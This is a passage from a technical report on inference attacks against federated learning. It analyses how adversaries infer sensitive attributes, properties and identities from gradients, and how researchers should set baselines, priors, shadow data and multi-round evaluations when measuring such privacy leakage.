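| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Model confidence × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The result for race was 6% because the attack chose among seven values and ignored how common each one is. Combining confidence with imputation gave the best results, but in three of the four columns it beat imputation alone by only one or two points. The gain was five points for sex in the census data, so the model helped there.

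Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack infers rare values, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the adversary pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 hospital patients, of whom 28% were Hispanic. They varied the number of complete records the adversary held and added a white-box attack, which finds the ten neurons in the model whose activity best tracks the sensitive value.

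| Precision on the top 100 | 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Confidence combined with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack combined with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model's interior made little difference to an adversary who already knew the population well, but doubled the precision of one who knew it poorly. The model mostly leaked a pattern in the population. When the researchers removed the roughly 39 most exposed patients from the training data and retrained, about 23 of them were still exposed. Jayaraman and Evans still regard this as a privacy risk when the population's statistics are not public, because the inference harms a person wherever it came from, although withholding one's own record would not prevent it.

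Their experiments used finished models, and a gradient is a more direct source of information about a record. In the worked example at the start, dividing the numbers in record A's gradient revealed the patient's sex with certainty, without population statistics. So the finding that attacks mostly impute may not apply to gradient attacks, although the lesson about baselines does. Property inference is closer to imputation. If the hospital has deleted the sex column, a record's gradient reveals sex only through the remaining fields, so no attack on that gradient can beat the best imputation from all of those fields. The accuracy of that imputation is a useful upper bound to report next to the baseline.

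### Other baselines, and a dispute about them

Changing the baseline has overturned several results. According to Francis, a 2014 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues on a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin appeared to gain 22% in precision over guessing from overall frequencies. The gain shrank to 3% when the baseline was the same attack on patients outside the training data, a result the team had already computed. Francis also showed that an attack on the 2010 US census, which inferred race and ethnicity from age, sex and census block, did worse than guessing the majority group in each block.

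*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary every field in a client's records except sex and compares the attack's accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing. An existing gradient attack reached 71% when the model predicted a category and fell to 50% when it predicted a number, once the client held more than 256 records. The paper deliberately excludes adversaries who know the population's statistics. Its records come from the same US survey as Jayaraman and Evans's census data, where imputation got sex right 59% of the time. Part of the 21-point gain over random guessing may therefore be available without any gradient.

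The baseline can also include the label that the model predicts. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) measure leakage beyond what the task's label reveals, because they argue that anyone who shares data for a task must accept that much. In CelebA, smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.69. If each is present in about half the photographs, someone who knows only whether a person is smiling can guess whether they have high cheekbones correctly about 85% of the time. This baseline suits an adversary who knows the label, but the adversary in Li and colleagues' experiments does not know it.

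Kabir and colleagues object that the imputation baseline is often unrealistically strong because it assumes auxiliary data that match the private data in every subgroup. On the Adult data, this ideal imputation was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% to 71% for attacks that query the model and 65% for imputation from mismatched data. When the attacks targeted the tenth of people whom the model seemed to expose most, their accuracy rose to 87%, compared with 78% for ideal imputation and 69% for imputation from mismatched data. These last three figures are hard to compare because each method chose its own tenth.

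They conclude that beating the mismatched baseline proves the model leaks. But that comparison is between two adversaries with different knowledge, so it doesn't isolate what the model adds. To measure what a gradient adds for a particular adversary, the baseline should use exactly the data that adversary holds, however poor. Francis instead wants the baseline to set a standard for what counts as a privacy loss at all, so he allows it the whole original data set minus the target. Both baselines are reasonable, but a report should say which one it uses.

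*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) randomises the target's sensitive value, as DeSIA does. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) keeps the real values and learns its baseline from an auxiliary data set that the adversary never sees. Formal bounds need a baseline too. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) prove bounds in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that take as an input the adversary's success without the output. For reconstruction attacks on photographs, the corresponding knowledge is a learned model of what images look like.

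### Estimating a prior and reporting its effect

The simplest way to estimate the prior is to count in a representative sample. With 1,000 people, a 10% share has a standard error of about one percentage point, and with 50 people about four. An adversary cannot estimate the prior by counting balanced shadow data, because the balance is artificial. Li and colleagues assume that the adversary estimates it by drawing many records from the population.

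Sampling error is usually less of a problem than sampling the wrong population. In the Texas data, 28% of patients were Hispanic overall, but only 19% were in the 266 smallest hospitals. A very large sample from those hospitals would give a precise estimate of the 19%, not the 28%.

An adversary who sees gradients from many clients can also estimate the share from its own flags. If f is the fraction of clients it flags, then f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and therefore

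π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If an attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% flags 5.9% of clients, the estimated share of clients with the value is 10%. This is accurate only if the error rates measured on shadow data also hold for the real clients, and small errors in the FPR change the estimate a lot when the value is rare.

When the true prior is unknown, Jebreel and Sánchez advise considering several plausible ones. An evaluation should vary the share in the test data separately from the share the adversary assumes, as the table above does for the condition. AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR need reporting only once, but success rate, advantage and precision need a value for each prior. Reporting the prior at which the guess changes, 1/(1 + likelihood ratio), also helps. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, this is 25%, so the guess is the same for any prior between 5% and 15% but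 can change between 20% and 30%.

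## Shadow data: how much the adversary needs and how similar it must be

An adversary uses its shadow data to learn how a gradient computed on women differs from one computed on men. The prior covers only how common each answer is.

### The attack step by step

Take property inference on the Adult census data, where the adversary wants to know the sex of the 16 people behind one gradient and the model never sees the sex column. Li and colleagues build the attack like this:

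1. The adversary collects shadow records. Each record needs the fields the model uses, the label the model predicts, and the secret.
2. It picks an answer, say "women", and draws 16 of its shadow women at random. It does this many times for each answer, reusing the same records in different combinations.
3. It loads the current model and computes the gradient of every batch, just as the client would.
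4. It shortens the gradients.
5. It trains a classifier to predict the answer from the shortened gradient.
6. It shortens the observed gradient in the same way, runs the classifier on it, and combines the output with the prior.

The resampling in step 2 produces many training examples from few records. With 500 women, the adversary can form more than 10²⁹ batches of 16. But these batches still describe only 500 women, and the fewer the records, the more the batches overlap. Two random batches of 16 share about half a record on average with 500 women, and about five records with 50.

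Step 3 uses the current model because the same record gives a different gradient on a different model. In the worked example at the start, one training step raises patient A's predicted stay from 5 to 5.45 days and changes the gradient from (−6, −2, −2) to (−4.65, −1.55, −1.55). An adversary who used last round's model would train its classifier on gradients 29% too long for this patient. Li and colleagues therefore train a new classifier for every round.

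The method goes back to the batch property classifier of Melis and colleagues, whose adversary takes part in the training. In every iteration, the adversary uses the latest model to compute one gradient on a batch with the property and one on a batch without it. It then trains a single classifier on the gradients from all iterations. Random forests with 50 trees worked best, except on text, where they used logistic regression on the words present in the batch. The words that most strongly indicated a review of an obstetrician included "pregnancy" and "delivery". Training a classifier took less than a minute on average.

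Melis and colleagues gave their adversary a lot of data. They split each data set evenly between the adversary and its target, so the adversary had about 6,600 of the 13,233 photographs in a set of faces.

Melis and colleagues also attacked federated averaging, where the adversary must use its shadow records to simulate all of the client's local training rather than compute a single gradient. The attack detected two people's faces in the training data but failed for two others. They note that inference fails when the model does not internally separate the features the adversary is looking for. More shadow data would not help in that case.

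### Secrets with an order, and secrets with new answers

Distribution inference needs a small change to step 5, because its six answers are ranges of a proportion and have an order. Li and colleagues train five classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that the true range lies above a given one. Subtracting neighbouring estimates gives the probability of each range:

P(range 3) = P(above range 2) − P(above range 3)

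The five classifiers are separate, so their estimates can be inconsistent. If one estimates a 50% chance of being above range 2 and another estimates a 60% chance of being above range 3, the formula gives range 3 a probability of −10%.

User inference needs a larger change, because the people the adversary wants to identify are usually not in its shadow data. A classifier trained on 30 speakers can only name one of those 30. Li and colleagues train a neural network as such a classifier, then remove its last part, which names the speaker. The remaining part, an encoder, turns a gradient into a list of 50 numbers (100 for face photographs), and gradients from the same person should produce lists that are close together.

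At test time the adversary encodes the observed gradient and the gradients of the five candidates' sample batches, and measures how far each candidate's is from the observed one. The probability of candidate i is

P(i) = e^(−distance to i) / (sum of e^(−distance) over all candidates)

If the distances to five candidates are 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5, the nearest candidate gets a probability of 51%. The adversary needs two kinds of shadow data. Records from many other people train the encoder to tell one person's gradients from another's, and a few records from each candidate serve as references for comparison. The candidates' records may be harder to get. Melis and colleagues point out that any large set of labelled photographs is enough to infer a property such as sex, but that recognising a particular person requires photographs of that person.

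### Results with 100 and 1,000 records

On the Adult data, Li and colleagues' property inference attack reached an AUROC of 0.92 with only 100 shadow records. The next table gives the AUROC on all five data sets when the adversary combines all the rounds it observes and has the default amount of shadow data (1,000 records, except for user inference).

| Attack | Adult | Health | CREMA-D | CelebA | UTKFace |
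|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | 0.999 | 0.812 | | | |
| Property inference | 0.992 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.917 |
| Distribution inference | 0.885 | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.952 | 0.766 |
| User inference | | | 0.681 | 0.894 | |

The attacks are weakest on Health and CREMA-D. In Health, 18.9% of patients have "unknown" as their sex, and Li and colleagues think this explains the weak result, because the value is unrelated to the other fields. More shadow records would probably not help much. For user inference on CREMA-D, they suggest that the audio features, chosen for recognising emotions, reveal little about who is speaking. Another possible cause is that the 30 shadow speakers may be too few for the encoder to learn how voices differ. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a run with more shadow speakers would.

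### Why a coarse secret needs little data

A simple classifier shows why 100 records can be enough. The adversary averages the gradients of the women and of the men in its shadow data, draws a line from one average to the other, and scores an observed gradient by how far along the line it lies. If the line points in exactly the right direction, the scores for women and men are d standard deviations apart, where d is the separation defined in the section on the threat model. If the line is off by an angle θ, the separation shrinks to d·cos θ.

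With few shadow records the two averages are imprecise, so the line is off by a random angle. Let p be the number of values in the shortened gradient and s the number of shadow records per answer. Suppose each value varies between records with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others, and the true averages for women and men are a distance Δ apart. The average of s records has a variance of 1/s in each value, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/s. Over p values, the squared length of the random error is about 2p/s, compared with Δ² for the true difference. Hence

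cos θ ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 2p/s)

Averaging over a batch of k records divides the noise by √k, so an adversary who knew the right direction would get d = Δ√k. With the table's values of Δ = 0.75, k = 16 and p = 100, that adversary's d is 3.

| Shadow records (both answers together) | Separation achieved | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2.90 | 0.98 | 72% |
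| Unlimited | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |

The formula depends on p/s, so if the difference between women and men showed up in only ten values and the adversary knew which ones, 100 records would do as well as 1,000 do here. Li and colleagues' attack did better with 100 records than this example, perhaps because a few values in the census gradients carry most of the information about sex.

An adversary can easily learn to infer a binary attribute because it has to find only one direction in the gradients that separates the two values. Distinguishing four ethnic groups takes several directions, and reconstructing a photograph takes a rule for predicting each pixel.

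### Why confident identification needs more

In the table above, going from 1,000 to 10,000 records raises the AUROC by only 0.03 but the TPR at 1% FPR by 23 percentage points. Li and colleagues' results for property inference on Adult suggest a similar pattern. Under the model with two normal curves, their AUROC of 0.92 with 100 records corresponds to a TPR of about 37%, and their AUROC of 0.992 with 1,000 records to about 86%. This comparison is rough because the two adversaries may have observed different numbers of rounds.

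The adversary also needs enough shadow data to set its threshold. To wrongly flag only 1% of the batches of men, it has to know what the most misleading 1% look like, and a small sample may contain none of them. Suppose one man in 200 has an unusual record that makes any batch containing it look like a batch of women. About 8% of batches of 16 men contain such a record, but an adversary with 50 shadow men has a 78% chance of having none. If it has none and sets its threshold for a 1% FPR, its actual FPR will be about 9%. Resampling the shadow men would not reveal the problem, because none of the resampled batches could contain the unusual record. With 500 shadow men, the chance of having no such record falls to 8%.

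Having few shadow records also limits how much an adversary gains from observing more rounds. With 100 shadow records, Li and colleagues' adversary did no better after observing ten rounds than after five, for reasons given in the section on rounds.

### Learning to rebuild records

Reconstruction can use shadow data too. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to reconstruct a record from its gradient. Their adversary computes the gradients of its shadow images on the current model, then trains the network to recover the images from them. The order of images in a batch does not matter, so training compares the outputs with the true images in whichever order fits best.

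The private data were small colour photographs from CIFAR10, a set of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the adversary had up to 50,000 other photographs from the same set. The error fell steadily as Wu and colleagues increased that number, but 5,000 images did nearly as well as 50,000. When the client altered its gradients as a defence, the attack had a lower error with only 500 images than two older attacks that search for a matching image. Without a defence, the better of the older attacks had the lower error, even when the adversary had all 50,000 images. Wu and colleagues tried no sizes between 500 and 5,000, so the error may level off well before 5,000.

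These numbers come from gradients of single images. Wu and colleagues tested batches of up to four images, and they expect larger batches to make learning harder.

### What similar has to mean

Li and colleagues draw their shadow and private records from the same data set, so their results don't measure how much a mismatch weakens the attack. The line-drawing classifier helps to predict this. Shadow records can differ from private ones in many ways without weakening the attack, as long as the difference between the two answers' gradients points in the same direction in both sets. If hospital patients are older than the adversary's shadow patients but sex affects both groups' gradients in the same way, the line is still right. If the direction is off by 60 degrees, d falls from 3 to 1.5, the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86, and the TPR at 1% FPR from 75% to 20%. Collecting more of the same mismatched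 records reduces the random error from a small sample but does not correct the angle.

A mismatch can also shift the scores for both answers by the same amount. This leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the adversary's threshold is then in the wrong place. With d = 2 and an upward shift of one standard deviation, the success rate for two equally likely answers falls from 84% to 74%, and an attack calibrated for a 1% FPR has an FPR of 9%.

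Wu and colleagues tested mismatch by splitting the ten classes of CIFAR10 in half and training the shared model on one half. They gave the adversary images from the other half, plus a varying share from the training half. With no images from the training half, the reconstruction error was very high. With 250 of them, about 1% of the adversary's data, the attack again beat both older attacks on defended gradients.

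They then found a way to do without matching images. They converted the mismatched images into spatial frequencies, which describe an image by its coarse and fine patterns instead of its pixels, and measured each frequency's mean and variance. They generated random images with the same statistics and added them to the training data. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Change to the gradient | Learned attack, matching images | Learned attack, mismatched and random images | Search with an image generator | Search by Geiping and colleagues |
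|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Only the signs | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.091 | 0.116 |
| Only the largest values | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.138 |
| Added noise | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.124 | 0.150 |

When Wu and colleagues matched the statistics of the pixels instead of the frequencies, the error on unaltered gradients tripled to 0.045. They think matching the frequencies helps because it keeps the random images closer to real ones. So the adversary needed examples with some of the structure of photographs, but they didn't have to be pictures of the right things.

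On text, the adversary needed even less. Wu and colleagues gave it only the frequency of each word, which it used to generate nonsense by drawing every word independently. On sentences from CoLA, a dataset for judging grammar, the attack recovered 52% of words when trained on nonsense and 62% when trained on real sentences. On Wikipedia text, training on nonsense worked slightly better, recovering 91% of words against 90% for real text. When clients sent only the signs of their gradients, the figures were 88% for nonsense and 71% for real text. Wu and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a network trained on real text learns to guess a word from its neighbours, while one trained on nonsense has to rely on the gradient.

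### When mismatched data appear to help

A better score with mismatched data can also mean that the score is a poor measure. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reconstruction attacks. Most of them work from a trained model, not from shared gradients, so the results do not carry over directly. When the researchers replaced the adversary's data with a similar set, such as a different collection of face photographs, the attacks that produced the best images got moderately worse. These attacks use a generator trained on the adversary's data, and Wen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attacks do more than copy that data.

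An attack that produced poor images gave the opposite result. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, was 330 with a mismatched set of everyday objects and 358 with data from the right distribution. Lower is better, and the best attacks on face photographs scored around 85 to 130. The same attack's score also varied between 230 and 362, with no clear trend, as Wen and colleagues changed the number of photographs in the model's training data. The 28-point difference is therefore weak evidence about which data are better.

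Wen and colleagues also added a black square to some of the training images and gave this attack examples with the square, but the square never appeared in the reconstructions. Because the attack failed to use such an obvious clue, it is a poor way to measure how much shadow data can help an adversary.

### Simulating whole clients

An adversary that sees only the result of a client's local training needs more than shadow records. It must also simulate that training, and it may assume the wrong amount of data, length of training or mix of classes. Several recent attacks use such simulations to infer a client's label distribution, the share of its records in each class. For a hospital, that could be the share of scans that show a tumour.

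In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) first estimate how many records the client has. They train a simulated client on shadow data and double or halve its data set until the length of its gradient is close to the real client's. They then simulate many clients with data sets of that size and different class mixes, and record how accurate each client's model is on each class after every round. A second model learns to predict the class mix from these accuracies. The experiments used 1,200 simulated clients, 900 for training and 300 for testing.

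The size estimate is less reliable than it seems. By the paper's own formula, averaging over more records shortens the gradient on average because it removes noise, yet the search adds records when the simulated gradient is too short. The search probably works because a client with more data takes more local steps, which makes the total change longer. If so, the adversary also has to know how many passes the client makes over its data.

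The test clients come from the same kind of simulation as the training clients, so the results show how well the attack works when the simulation matches real clients. On photographs of facial expressions with a skewed mix of classes, the predicted class shares differed from the true ones by a total of 0.10, compared with 0.41 for an earlier attack called Decaf. The maximum is 2, when the two distributions have no class in common. When the classes were almost balanced, the total difference was between 0.04 and 0.06 on three data sets. Always guessing equal shares would give an error of about 0.05 in that test, because each class's share varied by at most 10%.

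Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-Listing*, attack models that learn from networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The adversary has 20% of each data set, or about 540 papers in the smallest one. It splits these records among ten simulated clients in several ways: equal classes, random mixes, a single class per client, or some classes missing. It runs 50 rounds of federated training for each split and trains a classifier on the changes in the model's last layer. Nakarmi and colleagues also repeated the attack with artificially generated networks in place of real data. This table gives the total difference between predicted and true class shares when clients had random mixes.

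| Data set | Real shadow data | Artificial shadow data | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| PubMed (papers) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Amazon Computers (products) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.05 |

With artificial shadow data, the attack's error was about two to three times as large as with real data, but the attack still beat random guessing. Over all 20 combinations of data set and class mix, however, it did worse than random guessing nine times with artificial data and three times with real data. Most of the failures with real data involved clients with only one class. When classes were equal, the attack's error with real data was between 0.15 and 0.44, while always answering "equal shares" would have given zero error. The results also vary a lot between runs. For Amazon clients with a missing class, what appears to be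 the same set-up gave an error of 0.62 in one table and 0.12 in another, so small differences between results mean little.

An adversary may also be able to use earlier updates as shadow data. *IntraShuffler* (2026) presents an attack that trains a surrogate model on public data from a similar domain or on earlier updates. The attack infers coarse facts, such as a client's class mix, even though clients add noise to their updates and a shuffler hides who sent them.

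### Measuring the effect of shadow data

A researcher can measure the effect of the amount of shadow data with a learning curve. This means keeping the private data, the batch size and the observed rounds fixed, and running the attack with 50 shadow records, then 100, 200 and so on, up to the most that a real adversary could plausibly collect. Each size needs at least five separate samples, because at 50 records the result depends heavily on which ones the adversary has. The researcher should plot the TPR at a low FPR as well as the AUROC, since the AUROC usually levels off earlier. If the curve is still rising at the end, an adversary with more data would do better than the experiment suggests. If it is flat, more records no longer help this classifier, although a better classifier might still improve.

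The classifier's scores on three sets of batches help to explain a disappointing result: the batches it trained on, batches from shadow records it never saw, and the private batches. The numbers below are invented to show the patterns.

| Training batches | Unseen shadow records | Private batches | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Too few shadow records, so the classifier has memorised them |
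| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | Shadow data that differ from the private data |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Little information in the gradient, or a weak classifier |

The researcher has to set aside records for testing before forming batches. If the adversary has records of 50 women, makes thousands of batches from them and only then sets some batches aside, each test batch shares about five women with each training batch, and the classifier can score well by recognising them. Signs of overfitting include results that change a lot when the adversary draws a new sample of the same size, and an actual FPR far above the target.

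A researcher can measure the effect of similarity by deliberately mismatching the shadow data in one respect at a time. For the census data, the shadow records could come from another year, another region or only older people. If the share of women also changes, the prior and the gradients change together, and their effects cannot be separated. Training on balanced classes and supplying the correct prior separately avoids this. For attacks that simulate clients, the researcher should also try wrong guesses about the client's data set size and number of local steps. It is then worth replacing 1%, 10% and 50% of the mismatched records with matching ones, as Wu and colleagues did, because a real adversary may well have a few good records and many poor ones.

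A real adversary cannot compute the score on private batches because it does not know their secrets. It can check for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell its shadow gradients from observed ones. If the classifier does much better than chance on held-out gradients, the shadow data differ from the private data in some way, though perhaps not one that matters for inferring the secret.

When the adversary knows part of the record, larger and more similar shadow data also improve the baseline guess, so every point on these curves needs its own baseline.

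## Observing several rounds

A hospital that takes part in fifty rounds of training sends out fifty gradients. An adversary that keeps them all can usually guess the secret better than one that holds a single gradient, but the gain depends on how much new information about the secret the later gradients add.

### Combining the evidence

Let R now stand for the number of rounds the adversary observes, and g₁ to g_R for their gradients. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer a after all of them is

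P(a | g₁, …, g_R) = P(a) × P(g₁, …, g_R | a) / P(g₁, …, g_R)

The difficult term is P(g₁, …, g_R | a), the probability of the whole series of gradients given the answer. A classifier trained on all the gradients at once could in principle estimate it. But ten gradients of the CREMA-D speech model contain 677,160 numbers, and Li and colleagues consider this approach generally infeasible. They assume instead that the gradients are independent once the answer is known. If the gradient of a batch of women looks unusually male in round 3, for example, the one from round 4 is no more likely to look male. The difficult term then becomes a product with one factor per round:

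P(g₁ | a) × P(g₂ | a) × … × P(g_R | a)

Bayes' rule for a single round turns each factor into P(a | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ) / P(a). After this substitution, the prior P(a) appears once in the numerator and R times in the denominator, so R − 1 copies remain in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

log P(a | g₁, …, g_R) = log P(a | g₁) + … + log P(a | g_R) − (R − 1) log P(a) + C

The constant C is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The adversary adds the logarithms of its single-round classifiers' outputs and subtracts the extra copies of the log prior.

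The correction matters because every single-round probability already includes the prior. Suppose 68% of batches hold men, and the adversary estimates a 50% probability of men from each of three gradients taken alone. Multiplying the three probabilities and normalizing, without the correction, gives 50% again. But each gradient lowers the probability of men from 68% to 50%, so it is evidence for women, with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 to 1. Together, the three gradients give a ratio of 9.6 to 1. The prior odds are 2.1 to 1 for men, so the final odds are 4.5 to 1 for women, and the probability of men is 18%.

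Without the correction, the attack can also produce near-certainty from gradients that contain no information. Each classifier then returns the 68% prior for men, and multiplying ten such results and normalizing gives a probability above 99.9%.

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of examples of each answer, its scores don't include the prior, so the adversary sums the log scores over the rounds and adds the log prior once. Before taking logs, it should replace any score of zero with a small positive number, because a single zero rules out an answer no matter how strongly the other rounds support it.

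### When every round repeats the same error

In Li and colleagues' game, the challenger draws one batch and reuses it in every round, which makes the independence assumption doubtful. Suppose a batch of 16 women from the census data happens to include many who work long hours in mostly male occupations. Its gradients will tend to resemble those of a batch of men in both round 1 and round 10, because they are computed from the same women's records.

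The model with two normal curves shows what this costs the adversary. Let each round's score have a standard deviation of 1 and a separation of d between the two answers. Let ρ be the correlation between a batch's scores in two different rounds, measured among batches with the same answer. Adding R scores makes the distance between the averages R times as large. The variance of the sum is R + R(R − 1)ρ, because it includes R variances and R(R − 1) covariances. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the separation after R rounds:

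d_R = d × √(R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ))

The table uses d = 0.5, a weak attack that is right 60% of the time in one round.

| Observed rounds | AUROC if errors are independent | AUROC if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.74 |

As R grows, the fraction under the root approaches 1/ρ, so the separation can never exceed d/√ρ, or 0.91 here. With a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of rounds gives the same separation as 3.3 independent rounds. Correlation makes a larger difference to confident identification. Ten rounds raise the TPR at 1% FPR from 3% to 23% if the errors are independent, but only to 7% if they are correlated.

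The value of 0.3 is illustrative, since Li and colleagues do not report the correlation. An adversary can estimate the correlation because it has the model from every round it observes. It computes the gradients of each held-out shadow batch on all these models, scores them, and measures how strongly scores from the same batch correlate across rounds.

The correlation should be lower for a real client that takes a fresh batch each round, since the unusual women in one batch may be missing from the next. It should also be lower when a defence adds new random noise each round. Noise that makes a single gradient almost useless to an adversary may therefore protect much less well over fifty rounds, which is why the total guarantee of differential privacy weakens with more rounds.

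### Overconfidence

An adversary that ignores the correlation between rounds will be too sure of its answer. Suppose two answers are equally likely beforehand and each of ten rounds favours "women" at odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds gives 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. But with a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the summed scores is 3.7 times as large as the adversary assumes (1 + 9 × 0.3). The logarithm of the odds should therefore be divided by 3.7, which gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

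The adversary guesses "women" with or without the correction, and the ranking of batches does not change, so neither the success rate nor the AUROC shows that the adversary's stated confidence is badly wrong. The success rate does suffer when the prior is uneven. If only one batch in ten holds women, the uncorrected odds are 58 to 9 for women, and the adversary guesses "women". The correct odds are 3 to 9, so that guess is wrong three times out of four.

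An adversary that sums log odds over several rounds can correct for overconfidence with shadow batches that it did not use for training. It runs the whole attack on them, checks how often the answers to which it assigned a probability of 98% are right, and shrinks the summed log odds until the assigned probabilities match the actual rates.

### Comparing gradients across rounds

The ceiling in the table applies to an adversary that scores each round separately and adds the scores. An adversary that compares gradients across rounds can learn things it couldn't learn from any single round. For example, the two patients from the start of the report are 3 and 5 decades old, but dividing −13 by −3 in their averaged gradient, (−13, −3, −3), gave 4.33, which matches neither age.

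After one training step, the parameters are 1.13, 2.03 and 0.03. If the same two patients form the next batch, their averaged gradient is (−10.55, −2.42, −2.42). Dividing the first number by the last now gives 4.36, which is no more useful. But the adversary knows how the model changed. Each patient's prediction, and therefore their error, rose by 0.13 times their age plus 0.06. The average error, which is the last number in the gradient, rose by 0.58, so the average age must be (0.58 − 0.06) / 0.13 = 4.

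The first number in the gradient, the average of error times age, rose by 2.45. This rise equals 0.13 times the average squared age plus 0.06 times the average age. Since the average age is 4, the average squared age is (2.45 − 0.24) / 0.13 = 17. The only two numbers with an average of 4 and an average square of 17 are 3 and 5, so the adversary can recover both ages exactly from two averaged gradients of the same batch.

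This calculation needs exact gradients, a known batch size and a model simple enough to solve by hand. The equations are much harder to solve for neural networks and larger batches, and noise can make them useless. Still, reusing a batch helps an adversary who can exploit the differences between rounds, because it provides several observations of the same records. An adversary who adds up scores will instead repeat its errors.

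### Why mutual information does not add up

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the gradients reduces uncertainty about the secret. Li and colleagues use it to explain why some defences work, but they point out that the mutual information between the secret and all the gradients is not the sum of the values for single rounds. For two rounds, the exact relation is

I(a; g₁, g₂) = I(a; g₁) + I(a; g₂ | g₁)

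The last term is the information the second gradient gives someone who has already seen the first. It is zero if the second gradient repeats the first. It can also be larger than the information the second gradient gives on its own, as it is for the patients' ages.

For the attack with d = 0.5 and two equally likely answers, one round reveals about 0.044 bits. Ten rounds reveal about 0.35 bits if the errors are independent and about 0.11 if their correlation is 0.3, compared with the 0.44 bits obtained by adding up the rounds. Even independent rounds fall short of the sum because each one leaves less to learn, and a secret with two answers contains at most one bit. A limit on the mutual information in each round therefore does not translate directly into a limit for the whole training run. Li and colleagues also note that estimating mutual information requires knowing the data distribution,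 which may be difficult when the data are spread over many parties.

### What the experiments found

On most of the five data sets Li and colleagues tested, the adversary did better by combining all the rounds it observed than by using any single one. For attribute and property inference on the Adult census data, this advantage was largest with batches of four records and shrank as batches grew, because the attacks were approaching their maximum success.

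The attacks on single rounds became weaker as training went on. Li and colleagues explain that gradients shrink as the model fits its data better, which makes the differences between them harder to detect. In the hospital example, every number in a patient's gradient is a multiple of the error, so the gradient is zero when the model predicts that patient's stay perfectly. In an extreme case they mention, the model has memorised a record completely, and an attacker may be able to learn about the record from the finished model but not from the record's gradient.

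Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, saw a similar decline in membership inference on images of handwritten digits. Early in training, their detector gave clearly different scores to updates computed with and without the target image, but later the scores overlapped. An adversary who sees only the first five rounds could therefore be stronger than one who sees the last ten, and a threat model should state which rounds the adversary observes as well as how many.

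Most surprisingly, an adversary with only 100 shadow records did no better on the Adult data with ten rounds of gradients than with five. Li and colleagues think that the small gradients of the later rounds vary so little that the adversary needs more shadow data to train the classifier on them, and that the classifier's errors accumulate when the adversary adds up the rounds.

Uninformative rounds could cause this. For example, five rounds with a separation of 0.5 each and independent errors give an AUROC of 0.79. If the adversary adds five rounds whose scores vary just as much but contain no information, the AUROC falls to 0.71. A well-calibrated classifier would avoid this drop because it would return roughly the prior in an uninformative round, but a classifier that has memorised 100 records may still return confident scores. The result therefore doesn't show that later gradients are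 harmless, since the same gradients might have helped an adversary with more shadow data.

### Averaging scores, and secrets that change

Melis and colleagues combine rounds more simply, by averaging the classifier's scores over all iterations to decide whether a participant's entire data set has a property. Averaging dilutes strong evidence. If the classifier gives 50% in nine rounds and 99% in one, the average is 55%, while the Bayesian combination with equal priors gives 99%. But averaging is less vulnerable to a single round in which the classifier is confidently wrong.

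Melis and colleagues tested the effect of training time on 1,412 reviews written by students, with an adversary trying to infer the author's gender. The attack's AUROC was 0.98 after two passes over the data and improved as the adversary collected more updates. Two passes already produce many gradients, though, since a participant who holds half of the reviews and uses batches of 12 sends nearly 120.

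Both ways of combining rounds assume that the secret stays the same, which is not always true. In another experiment, Melis and colleagues trained the joint model to detect young adults in photographs, while the adversary tried to infer whether the people in each picture were all of the same gender. They included single-gender pictures only in iterations 500 to 1,500 out of 2,500, and the adversary's scores for individual iterations clearly showed when these pictures appeared and disappeared. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden this, since even a perfect classifier would have averaged 0.4.

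The timing of a change in scores can reveal sensitive information. When a new participant with photographs of a particular person joined training at round 250, that person's scores rose from around zero to almost 1. An adversary who knows who joined then can attribute the photographs to that participant, even if it sees only the combined update of all the other participants.

### Training on the whole sequence

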